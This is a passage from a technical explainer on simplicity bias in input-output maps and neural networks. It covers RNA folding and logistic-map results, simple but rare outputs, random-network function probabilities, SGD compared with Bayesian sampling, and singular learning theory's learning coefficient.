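|---|---|---|---|---|---|
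| RNA folding | chain of 55 nucleotides | pattern of bonds | 0.32 | 3.2 | under 0.1% |
| Daily rhythm of a cell | 15 parameters of a set of equations | rises and falls in a concentration | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Financial trading | random market movements | whether a price is above its usual level at each of 40 times | 0.60 | −4.38 | 0.6% |
| Plant growth | short list of growth rules | branching shape | 0.13 | 2.41 | 3% |

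In all four systems, the highest probabilities fell roughly exponentially as K̃ rose, at about the predicted rate. For the cell's daily rhythm, most outputs produced by random inputs had probabilities within a factor of 10 to 100 of the bound.

The values of a show how loosely K̃ corresponds to K. In Levin's coding theorem, one more bit of K halves the probability, up to a constant factor. For RNA, halving the bound takes about three more bits of K̃. The results therefore support an exponential decline, but they don't show that K̃ measures program length in bits.

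The bound also requires the map to be simple. To test a map that is not, the researchers multiplied 32-bit inputs by a 32 × 32 matrix of random 1s and −1s and recorded whether each of the 32 results was negative. More than half the inputs led to less than 0.1 percent of the outputs, but these frequent outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. Which outputs were frequent depended on the matrix, whose 1,024 random entries contain far more information than a 32-bit output. When every row of the matrix was a shifted copy of one simple row, the frequent outputs were simple.

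Other conditions are that the map has many outputs and far more inputs than outputs, is nonlinear, and does not mainly produce pseudorandom strings, for which K̃ would be far too high.

The logistic map, a very simple formula, repeatedly replaces a number x with μx(1 − x), where μ is fixed. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) found that the map showed simplicity bias only for some values of μ, and that adding measurement noise gradually removed the bias. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, researchers can't yet say in general which systems will show the bias.

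### Simple outputs that are rare

The bound only limits probabilities from above, so a simple output can still be rare. On a universal machine this can't happen, because the shortest program alone gives x a probability of 2^(−K(x)). But an RNA chain isn't a program in a general-purpose language, so there may be no short instruction that makes it fold into a given simple shape.

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) compares two symmetrical shapes for chains of 15 nucleotides. Both have a K̃ of 21.4, but one is about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer shape has several isolated bonds, which are hard to form.

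Equally simple outputs can have very different probabilities. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, 20 heads in a row have a probability of about 0.0008, while 20 tails have a probability of about 3.5 × 10^(−11). Both sequences are as simple as possible, but the first is about 23 million times as probable. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, suggest that many systems have simple but rare outputs because their outputs, like sequences of coin tosses, consist of roughly independent parts.

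They found such outputs in all four systems they examined. One system used economic data from the World Bank, with a 1 for each value above the series' average and a 0 for each one below. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s is common because any steadily growing quantity produces it. A string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle had the same K̃ but was about a thousand times rarer, because it requires one very low value among many high ones.

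To measure how much these outputs matter, Alaskandarani and Dingle took 10,000 pairs of outputs from each system and predicted that the simpler output in each pair would be more probable. They guessed when the two were equally complex. Guessing on every pair would be right half the time.

| System | Correct when random inputs generate the pair | Correct when the pair comes from a list of outputs |
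|---|---|---|
| Finite-state transducer | 79% | 63% |
| World Bank data | 81% | 80% |
| RNA, 35 nucleotides | 78% | 71% |
| Polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high for every system except the transducer, because the samples missed many rare outputs.

The predictions are better for random inputs because simple but rare outputs have little probability in total. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis explain this with a counting argument. We can describe an input p by describing its output x and then giving p's position among the inputs that produce x. There are 2^n P(x) of these, so the position takes n + log₂ P(x) bits. If f and n are given throughout, then

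K(p) ≤ K(x) + n + log₂ P(x) + c.

Suppose P(x) is Δ bits below the bound, so log₂ P(x) = −K(x) − Δ. The inequality becomes K(p) ≤ n − Δ + c, so every input that produces x is about Δ bits simpler than a typical n-bit string. Few strings are that simple, so the outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most 2^(−Δ+1), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, that is about 0.2 percent.

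The two RNA shapes fit this explanation. The most complex chain that folds into the rarer shape has a K̃ of 8.6, compared with 21.4 for the more common shape.

Using a more powerful computer doesn't remove simple but rare outputs. A desktop computer can run any program that fits in its memory, but if we use it only to simulate how random RNA chains fold, its outputs will have the same biases as RNA. Alaskandarani and Dingle therefore recommend expecting simple but rare outputs unless a system can run arbitrary programs and is given random ones.

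### Random neural networks

An artificial neural network computes a function by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine how strongly each neuron affects the next layer. Many parameter settings produce the same function, so each function corresponds to a share of the possible settings, much as it corresponds to a share of the possible programs.

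In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured these shares for a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and one binary output. The network computes one of 2^128 functions, because it outputs 0 or 1 for each of 128 possible inputs. A computer can check whether two settings compute the same function by comparing their outputs on all 128 inputs. This avoids the main difficulty with functions that have infinitely many inputs.

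In samples of up to 10 billion random settings, the r-th most frequent function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r). If this pattern holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of 10 billion can confirm only about the first ten.

The researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 bits and measured its complexity by Lempel–Ziv compression. All the frequent functions were simple. Frequency also correlated with other measures of simplicity, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function.

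Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, and 40 neurons can be arranged in about 8 × 10^47 ways. This part of the redundancy can't explain the result, because simple and complex functions share it and it largely cancels when the two are compared.

Compression is a crude measure of a function's simplicity because it depends on the order in which we list the inputs. For example, a function that returns the first of its seven input bits has the string of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones in the usual order, which compresses well, but in a scrambled order its string looks random.

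*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) uses entropy, which doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. It calculates entropy from the fraction of inputs for which a function returns 1, so functions that return almost all 0s or almost all 1s have low entropy. The paper shows that random networks favour such functions, and proves that in infinitely wide networks the bias gets stronger as layers of ReLU neurons, a common type, are added. However, entropy can't replace K as a measure of simplicity. The function that returns its first input bit has a very short program but the highest possible entropy, because half its outputs are 1s.

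A network of fixed size also isn't a universal machine, so some simple functions may be rare. Alaskandarani and Dingle report that simple but rare outputs occur in neural networks too.

### Does training follow the counts?

In practice, people train networks instead of choosing parameters at random. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, starts from random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on a few training examples at a time. Training could therefore favour some functions for reasons unrelated to the share of parameter settings that produce them.

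To test this, we can compare training with a much slower procedure, which draws random settings until one fits all the training examples. The probability that this procedure ends with a function f is the fraction of the fitting settings that produce f, which is f's Bayesian posterior probability. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimated this probability and the probability that training finds f, for a series of standard networks and datasets. The two probabilities correlated well, and the functions with the highest posterior probability were also the ones that training usually found. The study found smaller differences between the two procedures, but concludes that gradient descent isn't the main source of the networks' preference for simple functions.

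If training follows the counts, we can use a network's total weight to bound its error on new examples. Let P(S) be the probability that a random setting fits all m training examples in the set S. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem by which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error ε of the slower procedure satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

For example, if P(S) is 2^(−100) and there are 1,000 training examples, the error is at most about 7.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. P(S) is the total weight of all the functions that fit, so the bound depends on all of them, not just the simplest.

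The same study found signs that training adds its own bias. After training, the variance of the parameters was about a tenth of the variance assumed in the calculations. When the researchers used the measured variance, the bound on the error rose above 50 percent, which makes it useless for a question with two answers. They suggest that gradient descent may find better solutions than random sampling would. On the small network, ordinary gradient descent often failed to fit the training examples, so they used a variant that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong.

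### Weakening the bias

These experiments couldn't show that simplicity bias causes networks to predict well, because the researchers couldn't change the bias much. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed the bias more by using networks with tanh neurons, whose outputs level off for large inputs. Drawing the initial parameters from a wider range makes these networks behave more chaotically and weakens their preference for simple functions, but it hardly affects ReLU networks.

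Their main test again used functions with seven binary inputs, but the networks had ten layers of 40 neurons. They drew the initial parameters with a standard deviation of either 1, which gives a strong bias, or 8, which gives a weaker one. Each network learned from 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and then predicted the outputs for the other 64. The researchers repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points.

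The strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes when the correct function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training examples did no better than chance.

The weaker bias was still very strong. The simplest functions were an estimated 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network's function is about equally likely to have any complexity. This is roughly what happened with a standard deviation of 1.

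Even a small change in the exponent upsets the balance. If the probability of each function is proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 are together 2^10 (about 1,000) times as probable as those of complexity 20. Most random networks then compute complex functions, as do most of those that fit the training examples by chance.

Changing the initial parameters might also affect how well gradient descent works, which could explain the difference in errors without the counts. To address this, the researchers predicted the results of training from random networks alone. For each complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks that produced functions of that complexity by the chance that such a function would fit all m training examples. This chance is (1 − ε)^m for a function with error rate ε, and they averaged it over the five functions with the lowest error at each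 complexity. The predictions matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that training found, for both networks and several training set sizes.

The evidence from larger networks is less direct because they were too large for the researchers to repeat the full prediction. The researchers trained networks with layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 photographs of objects. Drawing the initial parameters from a wider range increased the errors on new images. For the digits, it also made random networks more complex, as measured by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how often small changes to an image change the network's answer.

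Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why networks with so many parameters predict well at all. They accept that training may add other useful biases, and think these biases probably account for much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4.

### Redundancy near a solution

A network's parameters are continuous, so we can't count their settings as we count programs. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, instead measures the volume of settings that do almost as well as the best one. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) explains the theory and connects it to Solomonoff's distribution.

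Let V(ε) be the probability that a randomly chosen setting has an error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, within ε of the smallest possible. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. Halving ε divides V(ε) by about 2^λ, so specifying a setting that accurate takes about λ more bits. The more redundant the model is near its best settings, the lower λ is.

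The following examples have two parameters, w₁ and w₂, each drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1:

| Error | Share of settings with error below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.008% | 1 |
| w₁² | 1% | 1/2 |
| (w₁w₂)² | 5.6% | 1/2 |

In the first example, both parameters have to be close to zero. In the second, only w₁ does, because w₂ has no effect. The third is like a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should always output zero. Its output is zero if either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross. The theory uses a second number, the multiplicity r, to describe the extra volume where the arms of the cross meet. Here r is 2, and in the other examples it is 1.

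The learning coefficient determines how many bits the model needs to encode data. Let Z be the probability of n independent observations, averaged over all parameter settings. Under Watanabe's conditions,

−log₂ Z = (bits needed with the best setting) + λ log₂ n − (r − 1) log₂ log₂ n,

apart from a term that stays bounded with high probability as n grows. The reason is that n observations can't distinguish settings whose errors differ by less than about 1/n. The best settings and those close to them have a share of about n^(−λ), which adds λ log₂ n bits.

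For a model without redundancy, λ is half the number of parameters. With 1,000 parameters and a million observations, the extra code length is about 10,000 bits. If redundancy reduces λ from 500 to 50, the extra length falls to about 1,000 bits.

### Describing one setting instead of averaging them all

With two-part minimum description length, we describe a single parameter setting and use it to encode the data. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models with redundancy, such as neural networks. They proved that if the model includes the true distribution, a suitable two-part code also uses λ log₂ n − (r − 1) log₂ log₂ n extra bits, apart from a bounded term.

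Averaging over all the settings therefore gives nearly the same total length as describing only one. As with sets of strings, a fixed random list of roughly n^λ settings probably includes a good one, and giving its position takes about λ log₂ n bits. Redundancy makes a good setting easier to specify because the description needs less precision.

Troiani and Murfet extend the connection to Solomonoff's distribution M. They construct a machine that uses random bits to choose a parameter setting and then generate data from it. A machine can't read all the digits of a continuous parameter before it starts printing, so theirs begins with a rough value and refines it while printing. At step t, the remaining imprecision changes the natural logarithm of the next observation's probability by at most 1/t². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, so the machine's probability for the whole string is always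 within a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2, of Z.

M includes this machine among its programs. If the machine's description has h bits, then

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ Z + h + 2.4

for every string of observations x, however long. For suitable models, −log₂ M(x) therefore exceeds the bits needed with the best setting by at most about λ log₂ n, plus a bounded term.

This upper bound can be far above the true value. If a 100-bit program computes the distribution that generates the data, coding the data with M takes at most about 100 bits more than coding it with that distribution, up to a constant, while λ log₂ n keeps growing with n. The learning coefficient λ describes how hard it is to find the right setting within a particular model, but M also includes programs that specify the right distribution directly.

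### Different programs for one function

A function may have several separate groups of good settings, each with its own volume, so the volume near one solution can differ from the function's total weight. The local learning coefficient is the learning coefficient near one particular setting.

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) apply this idea to Turing machines. They embed the machines' discrete codes in a continuous space of "noisy" codes, so each ordinary machine is a point with other codes around it. They relate the geometry near that point to the machine's internal structure, particularly how errors in its code combine. Two algorithms that compute the same function can have different geometries, so Bayesian inference can favour one over the other.

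For example, suppose two algorithms fit the data equally well, but one has a local learning coefficient of 10 and the other 12. After 1,000 observations, the ratio of their volumes is roughly 1000^(−10) to 1000^(−12), so the first is favoured by about a million to one, ignoring constant factors. Both algorithms make the same predictions, so they have the same K(f) and m(f).
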